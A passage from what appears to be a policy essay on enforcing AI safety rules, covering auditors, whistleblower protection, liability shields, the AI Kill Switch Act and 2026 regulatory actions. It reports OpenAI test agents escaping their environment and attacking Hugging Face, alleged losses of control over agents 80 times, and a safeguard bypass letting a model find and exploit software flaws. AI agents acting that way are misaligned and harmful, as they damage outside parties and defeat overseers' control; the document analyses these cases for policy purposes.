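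AB 1405, a 2025 California bill, takes a milder approach. It would require auditors of AI systems to enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. This would help expose dishonest auditors, but auditors would still depend on the companies that pay them.

Evaluators who work inside a company, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow, can learn more than an auditor who visits once a year, because they may be present when someone decides to skip a test. But a company that lets them in voluntarily can also ask them to leave. A law could require them to report any serious breach to the regulator, and give them a fixed term so that the company couldn't remove them for reporting it.

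Employees are often the first to know of a breach, and companies have ways to keep them quiet. OpenAI used to tell departing employees that they could lose vested equity if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. It dropped those terms in 2024 after journalists reported them.

SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law, but it protects only those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who saw a colleague skip the hospital test would have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports.

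The EU has opened a tool for reporting violations of the AI Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. In Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been pending in a House committee since May 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

If better whistleblower protection raised the chance of detection from 25% to 50%, the expected fine would rise by $300 million under the EU's rules but by only $250,000 under California's. California therefore needs larger fines as well as more whistleblowers.

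### Certificates in return for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy researcher Dean Ball, proposes protecting developers from lawsuits if a licensed private regulator certifies them. The regulator would audit each developer every year, and the protection would apply only to tort claims over what customers did with the developer's models. It would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or one whose own model escaped during testing. Hugging Face could therefore still sue, but the hospital patients usually couldn't if a criminal had used the model to attack them.

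Ball compares frontier models to telephones and electricity. The victims of a swindler can't sue the phone company, because so many people use telephones for so many purposes that the company can't answer for all of them. He thinks this applies even more to intelligence. If a developer had to pay for every foreseeable misuse, it would be hard to say which misuses were not foreseeable. He also points out that only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims, while the rest goes to lawyers and other costs.

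The comparison is weaker for the break-in model. The model would give a criminal a skill he lacked, which a telephone doesn't do for a swindler, and its developer knew that before releasing it. Phone and power companies also tend to accept heavy public regulation along with their protection, while Ball would leave most of the rules to the private regulators. The patients would lose their claims through a bargain between the developer and the government, and would get nothing in return except the hope that the private regulator was strict.

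Ball expects competition among regulators to produce better methods, and relies on the threat of revoking a lax regulator's licence to stop developers from choosing regulators for their leniency. That threat might not be believable. If four of the five leading developers used the same regulator, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Officials might well overlook the regulator's negligence instead.

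The audited firm would probably pay its regulator here too. Ball suggests requiring regulators' staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off the regulators' boards, and limiting how many staff come from the industry. These are good rules for staff, but the regulators themselves would still depend on developers' fees.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that government rules can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies meet without trying to do better. He was talking about the shutdown bill, but a certificate that ends a developer's liability could have the same effect. Weil wants liability because it makes a developer look for dangers that no standard covers.

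Ball allows for weaker versions. The protection could stop at, say, $500 million of property damage, or a certificate could create only a presumption that the developer had been careful, which victims could try to rebut. The presumption is better for the patients, because it would reward the developer for submitting to audits but still let them show that it ignored its own test result. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, also proposed certification by private bodies, and its original version offered certified developers a defence against some claims for injury.

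### Who may bring a case

Most of these laws give the people they protect no say in whether they are enforced. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek penalties. In Europe, the AI Office enforces the duties of developers of general-purpose models. Businesses that build products on those models can report suspected violations through a special channel, and members of the public can file complaints, but the AI Office decides how to respond.

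Legislators could give victims more power to enforce the duties. The EU's ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that individuals can enforce the ban directly in court, and that fines can reach 7% of turnover. A person in such an image knows she has been wronged and can prove it with the picture. A right to sue would help a patient endangered by a skipped test less, because she would rarely know about it, unless she also had access to the test records.

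There are good reasons to leave most cases about risk to officials, who can get confidential records and weigh the interests of everyone at risk. But officials may lack the staff or the political will to act, and the Kenyan patient can't vote them out. California could at least let foreign health ministries submit complaints, and it could require its attorney general to explain any refusal to investigate. This would give Kenya some formal role without letting it control the case.

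### Stopping a model before it does harm

A fine deters a company by threatening a penalty after a breach. A company has no reason to fear that penalty if the breach would leave nobody alive to collect it. Nor can a fine on its own undo a smaller disaster, such as a model's weights spreading to thousands of computers. Criminal liability for executives, which Australia is considering, is more frightening than a fine, because shareholders can pay a fine but executives would have to serve a prison sentence themselves. But prosecution, like a fine, would come only after the breach.

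A regulator can also fine a company before anyone gets hurt, for example when it skips a test, but the company may still decide that the release is worth the fine. If a model could cause an irreversible catastrophe, somebody has to be able to stop it. A licensing agency can withhold permission until the developer shows that the model is safe enough. A judge can grant an injunction, an order forbidding a particular activity, if the government or a victim shows that the activity is dangerous. An official with emergency powers can order a shutdown and let the courts review it afterwards.

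The American government showed in June 2026 how quickly it can take a model away from its users. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, allowing the model to find software weaknesses and show how to exploit them. The Commerce Department then restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

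The department could act before anyone died, which is the great advantage of such powers. But it was using export controls, which are meant to keep technology away from foreigners, not to protect the public from a dangerous model. If the developer had been able to check users' nationality, Americans could have kept using the model, and an American criminal could have used it to attack a hospital in Nairobi.

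A regulator with the power to stop models will sometimes stop safe ones. Suppose it tests 100 models, one of which is dangerous, and its test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The regulator would probably stop about six models, five of them safe. If each mistaken stop cost $50 million, the total would be $250 million, a small price for a good chance of preventing a catastrophe. It would not be worth it if the dangerous model threatened only $10 million of damage, or if officials left the safe models switched off for years. So regulators should use this power only against severe dangers, and companies need a quick way to challenge a stop.

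The AI Kill Switch Act has a fairly good process for challenging orders. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could go to a federal appeals court. Requiring the company to obey during the challenge makes sense when a wrongful delay could kill people and a wrongful shutdown would cost money.

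The bill is weaker on when the department may act. The department could order a shutdown only after deciding that an incident "has occurred". Incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, but also a loss of control in which nobody gets hurt. An order might therefore come in time to stop an agent that had started to misbehave. But in the hospital case the developer has only a worrying test result, so the department couldn't order a shutdown until the model had caused an incident.

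The definition also leaves out incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would cover the attack on Hugging Face, which started in a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped that environment. OpenAI could reply that the attack was still part of "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Lawmakers could settle this by adding that the exception ends as soon as a model enters an outsider's computer system.

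Thierer also thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a bill to stop a cyberattack immediately. He is right that a department that learns of an attack days later will act too late. The requirement that companies maintain a working shutdown mechanism may therefore be more valuable than the power to order its use, since company staff will usually notice trouble first. Neither would help once thieves had copied the weights. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. That power would cover the hospital case better, because officials could act on the risk without waiting for an incident.

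In late November, the Kill Switch Act was still in committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January.

### What regulators had done by December 2026

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and sent its first formal questions in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. One set covered the security of models, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A company that gives false or incomplete answers can be fined, and the AI Office may itself go on to evaluate a model.

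On 6 November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved, and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO and other reporters that the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said requests for information always come first and investigations could follow. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined anyone under these rules.

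In the United States, the FTC confirmed its inquiry into AI companies on 30 September. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that two weeks later it subpoenaed both companies for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that it also wanted some of their marketing materials. These would help the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

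The FTC was also expected to examine METR, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. Outside evaluators should expect some scrutiny if the public is to rely on them. When the FTC confirmed the inquiry, it had not said whether it had found any violations, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. It doesn't appear to have penalised anyone since.

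State attorneys general have gone further and sued. Most of their cases concern harm to chatbot users, but California's concerns danger to others. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified and that OpenAI had worked openly to fix.

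Bonta is relying on older laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices. News reports of the suit don't mention a claim under SB 53, and California doesn't appear to have collected a penalty under that law in its first eleven months. The older laws may suit the case better, since it is doubtful whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack.

The suit also shows how much enforcement depends on getting information. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but did not answer detailed questions about those incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations.

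Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If each of the 80 incidents counted once, the total would be $200,000. Californian courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a company deceived, and by that count, a million deceived customers would bring the total to $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it calls risky. It is also asking for a court order that OpenAI monitor its agents and test them in secure environments. This request matters most to companies an agent might attack next, because the order would prevent OpenAI from paying a fine and carrying on as before.
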